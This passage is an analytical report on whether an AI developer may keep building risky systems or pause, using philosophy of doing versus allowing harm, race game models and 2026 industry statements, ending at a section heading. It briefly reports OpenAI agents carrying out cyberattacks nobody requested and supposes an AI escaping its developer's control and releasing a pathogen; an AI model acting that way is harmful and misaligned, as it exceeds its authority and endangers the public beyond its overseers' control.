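# Causing an AI catastrophe by building versus leaving one to rivals by pausing

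## The choice between building and pausing, and the terms it needs

A company that develops advanced artificial intelligence may believe that its own systems could one day cause a catastrophe, and also that its rivals would continue if it stopped. It can keep building and risk causing the catastrophe itself, or pause and leave the risk to companies that may be less careful. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether causing a harm is worse than leaving others to cause an equal one, mostly using invented cases that weigh one life against five. AI developers face a version of this question in which the harm could reach nearly everyone.

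By 2026 people inside the industry were describing their own position in these terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) presents the dilemma as a choice between slowing down and risking falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking losing control. Evan Hubinger leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment science, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not.

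In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but promised that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wanted AI research paused as soon as possible to allow time for negotiating an international agreement, and resumed slowly only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how many years the safety work needs. But people who agreed on every fact could still disagree on the moral question of whether a company may run a risk itself to spare the world a larger risk from somebody else. Most of the vocabulary for discussing that question comes from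 philosophy.

### Building, pausing and catastrophe

Building means continuing to develop AI systems that have some chance of causing a catastrophe. A haulier who keeps a lorry on the road when its brakes may be faulty takes a similar risk on a small scale.

Pausing means stopping that development for a time. A pause is unilateral if one developer stops alone, whatever its competitors do; conditional if a developer stops only when others do; and coordinated if all developers stop by agreement.

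The steps that companies and their staff took in 2026 fit these definitions loosely. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, according to its announcement, which is quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was unilateral, but other research continued, and Lifland estimated that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes conditional promises. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic will delay its own models until its precautions are at least as good. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs moved towards coordination in July 2026 by asking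 the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case the world ever needs one (Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) prefers a separate term, pacing, which means that companies take the time to align and safeguard their models without halting training.

The moral difficulty is greatest when one company pauses alone. If every developer agrees to stop and keeps to the agreement, a company that pauses is not leaving the danger to a rival.

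In this report, "catastrophe" means an outcome that kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity, unless the context specifies a smaller one. Others define the term differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Hubinger's 10% figure is narrower, covering only the death of all humans. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly, to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as well as threats to human existence.

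### The standing example

Suppose a developer can either build an AI system or pause alone. If it builds, there is a 10% chance that its own system causes a catastrophe and a 5% chance that a rival's does. If it pauses, its own system causes no catastrophe, but there is an 18% chance that a rival's does. The figures are invented to keep the moral questions separate from the factual ones, and are not estimates of the real risks.

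| | Developer's own system causes it | A rival's system causes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Developer pauses | 0% | 18% | 18% |

The chances in each row can be added because at most one system causes the catastrophe. If the situation could repeat a hundred times, building would lead to fifteen catastrophes on average and pausing to eighteen, so building would avert three. But the developer's own system would cause ten of the fifteen and none of the eighteen.

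The example also assumes that the rival's share drops from 18% to 5% when the developer stays in the field. Anthropic gives a reason why something like this might happen. If careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research. A critic could object that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, so the rival's share might be higher if the developer stays. Hubinger's figure can't be used to settle this disagreement because it is a single number for AI from all sources. The choice between building and pausing depends on how such a number divides between the developer's own systems and other people's, and on how that division changes if the developer stops.

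### Doing harm and allowing it

A person who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, while a person who watches a swimmer drown and doesn't throw the life preserver within their own reach allows it. Both could have prevented the death. In the running example, building seems to risk doing harm and pausing seems to risk allowing it, but philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between doing and allowing, and this classification needs an argument.

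Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, warn against confusing the distinction between doing and allowing harm with several others. One is the distinction between intended and unintended harm. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed that person. Another is between making a harm certain and making it likely. A poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing still kills if the victim dies. No AI developer wants the catastrophe, and a 10% chance is far from certainty, but neither fact shows that a developer who builds would merely be allowing it. Allowing a harm also doesn't clear anyone of responsibility, since an owner whose houseplants die because he didn't water them is responsible for their deaths.

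The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. James Rachels attacked it in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied in 1989 that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is without it. Police need less reason to enter a home than a neighbour does, but if they break in without a good reason, that is, if anything, worse than a neighbour doing so. On Quinn's reading, a developer needs a stronger justification to build than to pause, but an unjustified pause is not thereby a minor fault.

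### Constraints and thresholds

Some philosophers go further and hold that a moral rule can forbid an act outright. A constraint is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome, like the rule that one may not steal a wallet even to stop a gang from stealing two. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that constraints do not arise from special relationships such as parenthood. Theories with such rules are called deontological, from the Greek for duty, and their main opponents are consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results. According to Rawling's *Deontology*, a consequentialist may have to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to minimize such killings by others, whereas a deontologist with an absolute constraint must not. The developer in the standing example is in a similar position, except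 that its act carries a 10% risk of killing everyone.

Writers on AI safety often call such a rule a "deontological bar". The phrase comes up in the argument between those who want to help the least irresponsible lab win the race and those who want to pause or ban the research, and its meaning is not settled. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* examines what these bars are and where they come from. In response, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that the supposed bar on supporting AI companies makes sense only for someone who believes the company has a reasonable chance of causing something like human extinction.

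Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold unless breaking them would prevent enough harm. Most people treat promises in roughly this way. They would break one to drive an injured stranger to hospital, but not to save the stranger a taxi fare. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), use the harsher case of torturing an innocent person, which the view might forbid if it would save two lives but permit if it would save a thousand. They also report the standard complaint that nobody can say why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine hundred.

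The prospect of human extinction does not by itself show that the threshold has been passed and that the constraint drops out of the AI case. On one version of the view, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, and in the standing example a worse catastrophe increases both the gravity of the wrong and the harm averted. Moreover, building averts three percentage points of risk, and the developer must create ten to do so.

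### Neutral and relative rankings

An agent-neutral ranking orders outcomes the same way for everyone, whoever causes them. An agent-relative ranking may differ between people, because it depends on who causes an outcome or who is close to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. If the only reason to phone a friend is that the call would make somebody happy, phoning an equally grateful stranger would do just as well, and the reason is neutral. If it matters that the person is the caller's own friend, the reason is relative. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, distinguished neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, from relative theories, which give different people different aims. Parents who save their own child rather than two strangers' children act on a relative aim, and most people think this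 is permissible.

On a neutral ranking that counts only the chance of catastrophe, the developer, its rival and a bystander should all prefer that the developer build, since the chance is 15% if it builds and 18% if it pauses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reasoned in roughly this way about taking a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he weighed the good the company does against its part in speeding up the race and in risky development. He felt worse about the field when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

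Under a relative ranking, the parties can disagree about whether the developer should pause. A developer that cares most about not being the cause will rank pausing first, because pausing cuts its own chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to zero. A rival with the same concern about itself would want the developer to build, because that cuts the rival's chance from 18% to 5%.

### When the two counts disagree

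The neutral count comes out for building in the standing example, and a rule against causing catastrophe comes out for pausing. They need not conflict. Write *b* for the chance that the developer's own system causes the catastrophe if it builds, *r* for the chance that a rival's does if the developer builds, and *s* for the chance that a rival's does if the developer pauses. Building has the lower total when

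*b* + *r* < *s*, or equivalently *b* < *s* − *r*.

Building lowers the total risk only if the developer adds less risk than it prevents its rivals from adding. In the example, it adds 10 points and prevents 13. Pausing always reduces the developer's own share to zero, so the rule against causing catastrophe never favors building, and it counts against building whenever *b* is above zero. The rule therefore conflicts with lowering the total risk only when *b* is above zero and smaller than *s* − *r*.

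Small changes to the figures remove the conflict. If a pause left the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe at 12% instead of 18%, pausing would have the lower total risk and would also keep the developer from causing one. The developer would need no moral theory to choose it. If the developer's own system were perfectly safe, the total risk would be 5% for building and 18% for pausing, and the rule would not forbid building. For Lifland, who expects an early pause to reduce the danger overall, there is no conflict. It remains for someone who agrees with Amodei that a pause is undesirable but accepts that building could end in catastrophe.

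Anyone who wants a verdict on such a developer has ten judgments to make, and several of them need a further term.

1. What would each option lead to? The example stipulates three numbers that a real developer would have to estimate, including how rivals would respond to a pause.
2. Would building count as doing harm if the system went wrong?
3. Would a pause remove a barrier? A barrier is something that stands between people and a harm and would have to fail or go for the harm to reach them, as a sea wall does. If a careful developer at the front of the field is one, then stopping resembles taking down the wall.
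4. How much responsibility passes through a rival's decision? Intervening agency is another agent's free and informed choice that comes between one's conduct and the harm, like the choice of a thief who steals an unlocked car and then runs somebody over.
5. Does it help the developer's case that someone worse would build anyway? The replacement argument is the defence that if I do not do this, someone else will, with results as bad or worse. Drug dealers use it.
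6. Does a rule against doing harm apply at all when the harm is only probable, and if so, at what probability?
7. How does responsibility divide among many developers? The hard cases involve overdetermination, where a harm has more than one cause and each would have been enough without the others, as when two people separately set fire to the same barn.
8. How do the two catastrophes rank from different standpoints? One way to express an answer is the break-even weight, the number of times worse a self-caused catastrophe must count for building and pausing to come out equal. A shopper does the same sum in asking how much better the dearer coat must be to earn its price.
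9. May a developer give extra weight to its own country or its own lab?
10. Could the judgment be the product of a known bias, such as a general preference for leaving things alone or a financial interest in carrying on?

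## Estimating what each option would lead to

A real developer has to estimate the three probabilities that the standing example gives. The 10% chance that its own system causes a catastrophe is mostly a judgment about engineering. The chances that a rival's system causes one, 5% if the developer builds and 18% if it pauses, are forecasts of how other companies and governments will behave, and the 18% depends on the kind of pause the developer has in mind.

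### Which pause, and for how long

The 18% estimate is for a unilateral pause, so a conditional pause needs a separate calculation. Suppose the developer offers to stop if its rivals stop too, and there is a 20% chance that they accept. If they refuse, the developer keeps building and the total risk stays at 15%. If they accept, secret projects might still leave a risk of 4%. The average risk from making the offer is therefore 12.8%, which is lower than the risk from building (15%) or pausing alone (18%). If a coordinated pause were already in force, only the 4% risk would remain. These figures are also invented, but a conditional offer will usually look good in estimates like this because the developer loses little if the others refuse.

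A coordinated pause is difficult because each side must be able to check that the others have stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by lab employees, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole field. Amodei's plan starts with checking, by giving outside evaluators access to each company much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments would follow. A company that has only admitted evaluators has not paused, so it still belongs in the "builds" row of the table.

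The estimate also depends on how long the pause lasts. The example gives a pausing developer a 0% chance of causing the catastrophe, which is right only if it stays out until the danger has passed. A developer that stops for six weeks and then resumes still has nearly all of its original 10% chance.

### How much time a pause buys

The AI Futures Project modelled several short slowdowns in December 2026. Lifland reported how far each would delay two milestones. One is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI as good as the top human researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The other is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Two of the slowdowns are waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to make future models more capable. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

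| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining does much less. Lifland thinks that the model's median of two to three days is a slight underestimate.

The estimates for the waiting periods rest on favorable assumptions. For the 14-day wait, the modellers assumed that the company would keep up the practice throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress. For the longer wait, they "generously" assumed that it would start in January 2027 and that the rule would cover every incremental improvement, so a company could not avoid it by releasing many small updates. They describe those results as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions.

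Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model for a later milestone, superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the delays are no longer than this because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results are in line with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same model.

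The value of a few weeks' delay depends on how much time there is and how much the safety work needs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the first of the two milestones in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China, and therefore that the risk can't become very small without an international agreement. A 14-day wait is far shorter than either period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, a 15% cap on computing power for research into new capabilities. They roughly estimate that it would gain about a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

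None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. To estimate how much a delay would change that probability, a developer must judge how much safety work could be done and what its rivals would do during the delay.

### Whether rivals' conduct is fixed

People who argue for racing usually treat the rivals' conduct as settled, and often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) If two countries both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country therefore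 does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, change two of the numbers. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters assume. If development goes twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they learn less about safety. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. The loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centers, and a small lead may not bring military superiority.

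After these changes, racing is no longer better in every case, but it is never worse. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. The revised payoffs alone therefore give a country no reason to hold back. The paper's reason is its further claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Racing may convince the rival that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is hopeless, whereas a country that holds back can still threaten sanctions or offer an agreement that both sides can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what, because they think no rival is that certain to race.

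The evidence that China is not racing to AGI was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Research had found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investment supported the idea that it was racing. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His announcement makes Chinese restraint harder to assume, although one company's spending plan doesn't show that the country has decided to race.

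Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest tells a state to stop. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which ruins both. A state that pauses gives up the speed and runs no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1. If the other state wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states *C*. Comparing the expected payoffs gives two conditions. Against a rival that pauses, a state does better to pause if

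*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1.

Against a rival that races, it does better to pause if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, and *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chances. *B* equals 0.15 divided by σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

For two equally capable states, with a prize that goes entirely to the winner (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. A conditional pause is therefore much easier to justify by self-interest than a unilateral one. Both thresholds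 fall if the prize is smaller (to about 0.8 and 5.9 when *W* = 0.7) or if uncertainty is higher (to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ = 0.2).

For some parameter values, the model also produces a situation like the standing example. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and the harm from losing control is set between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader has little to gain from extra speed, while the follower sees racing as its only chance to overtake.

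Even there, the model does not reproduce the developer's dilemma. Every racer in it is equally dangerous, and a state that pauses may still win safely. The total risk therefore always falls when one state pauses while the other races. With equally capable states and σ at 0.1, it falls from 15% to about 12%. States in the model race for supremacy, never to prevent a catastrophe. Racing could reduce the total risk only if the two sides' systems carried different risks, which Roussel and colleagues do not consider. Under the same settings, the rival's system would have to carry a risk above about 24%, compared with 15% for the state's own. A developer that says it builds to make the world safer is therefore making a claim about how much more dangerous its rivals are, or how much safer its presence makes them.

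The 15% is a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues draw it from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe, and those results would fit many other numbers. They also note that the model is too simple, because it has only two states and a single decision, and they expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium. Companies differ from states, since their payoffs include revenue and a government can order them to stop.

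### How rivals have responded to calls to slow down

Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how rivals react, though mostly to statements rather than actions. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Berkowitz (2026) tracked the replies that day in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer SpaceXAI, agreed within about an hour. Soon after noon, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier". By evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China.

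Anthropic announced its training delay and 14-day wait on 30 November. OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A Chinese press report, InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), describes these proposals as safety principles for the whole industry. It also quotes a user who suspected both companies of wanting federal protection before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. If rivals share that suspicion, they are less likely to follow a pause, because they will see it as a commercial move.

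The American companies' replies suggest that their conduct can be influenced, but they are weak evidence that any of these companies would stop if a competitor did, since agreeing with an essay commits a company to very little. A developer can allow for the difference by estimating each rival separately. It might divide the 18% into 11 points from American companies and 7 from Chinese ones, and expect a pause to change the American figure more.

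### How small a change reverses the count

Suppose a pause persuades one American rival to slow down, and the rivals' combined chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 18% to 14%. Pausing then has a lower total risk than building, 14% compared with 15%, so the moral conflict disappears.

A developer can't know in advance that it will persuade anyone. If success would lower the 18% to 14%, pausing has the lower expected total only if the chance of success is above 75%. If success would mean an international agreement that lowers the 18% to 8%, the chance only has to be above 30%. Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards is a bet on the second kind of success, which is less likely but would reduce the risk much more.

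The other figures are just as sensitive. Each row below after the first changes one number by four points.

| Assumption | Total if developer builds | Total if developer pauses | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% | 18% | Building |
| A pause persuades one rival to slow | 15% | 14% | Pausing |
| A pause encourages a rival to push ahead | 15% | 22% | Building |
| The developer's work makes rivals more dangerous | 19% | 18% | Pausing |
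| The developer underestimated its own system's risk | 19% | 18% | Pausing |

A developer that treats its rivals as fixed leaves out the second and third rows. The fourth row is easier to overlook, because the harm is part of the rivals' share even though the developer contributes to it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have worse algorithms to steal and would be distilling weaker American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he believes that a leading company also pulls its competitors towards safer practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence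 as well as towards better safety. If both effects are real, the 5% in the example is the net result of one that raises the risk and one that lowers it, and a developer has to estimate both.

Another common mistake is to compare one's own best case with a rival's worst. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are as likely to fail as to work, and that its system carries a 2% risk if they work and an 18% risk if they fail. The system's average risk is then 10%, as in the example. If the developer counts only the 2%, the total for building drops from 15% to 7%, and building's advantage over pausing grows from 3 points to 11. A company with money at stake can easily make this mistake without noticing. Amodei warns against a similar mistake in discussing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He writes that it would be wrong to dismiss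 this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Supporters of a pause can go wrong in the same way, by assuming that every rival would copy the pause and that all of a developer's safeguards would fail if it built. A fair comparison uses average figures for both options, or compares good cases with good cases and bad cases with bad cases. In the example, building and pausing differ by only three percentage points, and few developers could defend estimates that precise. A developer that puts the risk from its own system between 5% and 20% can't yet tell which option has the lower total risk, so it doesn't know whether it faces the moral conflict.

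## Deciding whether building counts as doing harm

Building carries less total risk than pausing in the running example, but someone could still argue for pausing by appealing to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Philosophers have explained that difference in several ways.

An invented case can help compare their accounts. A company trains an AI system and runs it in its own data centers. The system escapes the company's control and releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity, though nobody at the company wanted anyone to die.

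### Starting a sequence or letting one run

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article opened the modern debate, thought the moral line between doing and allowing harm depends on how an agent relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm, such as the sequence a coroner traces to explain a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four such relations. An agent does harm by initiating the sequence, or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by choosing not to prevent the sequence, or by enabling it, which means removing an obstacle that would have halted it.

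On Foot's account, the company did the harm because it initiated the sequence that ended in the deaths. It would also have done harm if it had instead taken over a dangerous system that the original makers were about to shut down, because it would then have sustained a sequence.

A developer might object that AI was already dangerous before it entered the field. Quinn's criticism of Foot helps to show why it doesn't matter when the danger began. Quinn imagined a man who regularly refuels his aged neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour freezes. The man has allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. Woollard's survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, concludes that the distinction depends on whether the sequence leading to harm is "appropriately independent" of the agent's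 behaviour, whenever it began. The developer's own system is not independent of the developer in this sense, though a rival's project may be. Woollard admits that Foot never explained what makes a sequence independent.

### Action and inaction

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguished harmful action from harmful inaction by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. For example, a rescue worker is driving two dying men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If she drives past, her driving is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only by explaining why she didn't stop. Her most direct contribution is an inaction, so she allows him to die. If the boulder is blocking the road and she pushes it down onto Charlie to get through, her most direct contribution is the push, and she kills him.

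The company did the harm, because its most direct contribution was to train and run the system. If it had paused and a rival's system had killed everyone, its most direct contribution would have been something it failed to do, such as staying ahead of the rival.

Quinn also thought that people can sometimes kill without acting. In his example, a passenger is travelling by train to rescue five people when he sees someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but lets it run on to reach the five. Quinn held that the passenger kills, because he controls the train and wants it to keep going. A company that saw its system misbehaving and left it running for the revenue would be in a similar position.

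Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, doubts that control and intention are the right conditions for doing harm rather than allowing it. A man who could stop a log from rolling into his enemy, and gladly doesn't, still only allows the injury. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when his car skids towards a pedestrian does harm without wanting to. The skidding car is the better model for an AI catastrophe that nobody intended. But while people have settled conventions about when a driver counts as doing what an ordinary car does, Woollard thinks they have yet to settle them for machines that steer themselves. A further question is how much of the responsibility shifts if the AI system is itself an agent.

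### What would have happened otherwise

Shelly Kagan considered a simpler test, under which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test, I do harm if I push someone's head under water, because they would have lived without me, but I allow harm if I watch someone drown who would have drowned anyway.

Kagan proposed the test to show how such tests fail. In one of his cases, a king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs the king for food. The king refuses and the brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the king does the harm, although he plainly only allows it. In another case, a king saves his wife from choking and stabs her in the leg at the same time. She is better off overall, but he still harmed her by stabbing her. Likewise, an AI company whose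 medical products had saved a million people would still have harmed anyone its system later killed.

Repairs to the test create new problems. Under one version, an agent does harm only if the harm would not have happened in the agent's absence. Frances Howard-Snyder gave the counterexample of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but Franz obviously killed the prisoner. Under another version, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent reacted differently. Nobody would then ever merely allow harm, because a person who watches a swimmer drown could have reacted by saving her. Kagan took failures like these as evidence against the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

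Jonathan Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, asks instead how many of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to the harm. Suppose a vehicle stands on a slope above a cliff. Only a few of a person's possible movements would push it over, so someone who pushes it makes it fall. Now suppose the vehicle is already rolling, and a rock in its path would stop it. Only a few movements would put the rock there, and nearly all the others would end with the vehicle going over the cliff, so someone who doesn't put the rock there allows the fall.

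The usual objection to Bennett's account involves a man in a room full of metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit. Keeping still is almost the only way to get that result, so on Bennett's account the man makes it happen by doing nothing. Most people disagree. The objection barely applies to AI companies, because building an advanced system requires people to act. Very few of the ways the company's staff could have spent those years would have produced the system that released the pathogen.

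Howard-Snyder's case of the assassin Sassan is harder for both Kagan's test and Bennett's. Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin waits across the street to do it if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan could do ends in Victor's death, and Victor would probably have died even if Sassan had never existed. Both tests therefore imply that Sassan merely allowed the death, even though he fired the bullet that killed Victor. Similarly, suppose a company releases an AI system that kills people, but a rival would have released an equally deadly system on the same day if the company had paused. Both tests would then imply that the company merely allowed the deaths its own system caused.

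In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard traces the mistake to the assumption that an agent does harm only if the harm would not have happened otherwise. An agent can cause a harm that something else would have caused anyway. If that were not so, whether building counts as doing harm would depend on facts that nobody could check. In the standing example, a pause would leave an 18% chance of a rival's catastrophe. If the two companies' risks were unrelated, a pause would have spared the victims in 82% of the cases in which the developer's system killed people. Under the mistaken assumption, the developer would have done harm in those cases and allowed it in the rest, and nobody could tell which were which.

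Carlsmith imagined the AI field without Anthropic and felt worse about it, which is much the same comparison as the one in Kagan's test. The comparison is relevant to the total risk, but it can't show that Anthropic would merely be allowing whatever harm its own systems did. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) separates the two questions by distinguishing two dimensions of harming, making a difference to a harm and contributing causally to it. In the standing example, building does well on the first dimension but badly on the second.

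### Being part of the sequence

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to complete Foot's idea. An agent does harm if a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows it if every relevant fact about that behaviour is a background condition. Facts suited to be links in a sequence are called "substantial", and the most important kind is positive facts, or facts that something is the case. If Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls downhill and crushes Victor, each step is a positive fact, so Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob declines to park his car in its way, his only connection with the death is that his car was not there. That is a negative fact about something that belongs to Bob, so he allows the harm.

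The company trained the system, the system released the pathogen, and the pathogen infected people. The company did the harm because this chain is unbroken. If the company had paused and a rival's system had released the pathogen, the company would normally be connected to the deaths through the absence of the safer system it could have built or the leading competitor it could have been. Woollard makes an exception for some absent barriers, such as one that belonged to the victim, and this exception matters in deciding whether a pause takes a protection away.

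All five accounts therefore support the ordinary view that a developer that trains and runs a system does the harm the system causes, at least when no rival was ready to build an equally deadly system.

### Components and published methods

The agreement ends when a company contributes to a system that somebody else builds. For example, a company might sell a component, such as training software, or publish a method that makes AI systems more capable, and another company might then use it in a system that kills people.

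| Account | Company trains and runs the system | Company sells a component or publishes a method |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Doing | Unclear, because the fatal sequence may start only when the other company builds |
| Quinn | Doing | Doing, because selling and publishing are actions |
| Kagan's test and Bennett | Doing, unless the same deaths would have happened anyway | Doing if the builder could not have managed without it, otherwise allowing |
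| Woollard | Doing | Possibly neither, if the harm runs wholly through the builder's independent choices |

Quinn's answer seems too broad. The power company that supplied the data center also acted, and few people would accuse it of killing anyone. Woollard avoids this problem by noting that people don't usually speak of doing or allowing harm when the sequence leading to it "ran wholly through another's independent will", or when it depended on a series of unlikely coincidences. She leaves open how that condition works and whether it should matter morally. The condition about another's will may cover publishing a method that a rival chooses to use. It fits less well if the component is a finished AI model that itself goes wrong inside the customer's product, because part of the sequence then runs through the seller's own system.

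The disagreement can change the developer's figures. Suppose 2 of the 5 points of rival risk in the "builds" row exist only because rivals use methods the developer published. On Quinn's account, the developer then has a 12% chance of doing catastrophic harm if it builds, compared with 10% if the rivals' choices exempt it. Rivals could also keep using the methods after a pause, so on Quinn's account pausing would no longer reduce the developer's chance of doing such harm to zero.

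Systems already on the market raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poisoner who put a lethal dose in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Keeping quiet is worse than an ordinary failure to help, though it isn't a second poisoning. If the poisoner had to choose between giving the warning and saving five strangers from drowning, most people would say the warning comes first. Yet the poisoner may not run over an innocent person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. A developer that pauses while its old models stay in use is in the poisoner's position if one of them turns out to be dangerous. It has a stronger duty to withdraw that model than to stop a rival's, but that duty wouldn't justify doing equal harm to somebody else.

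### Whether the line matters morally

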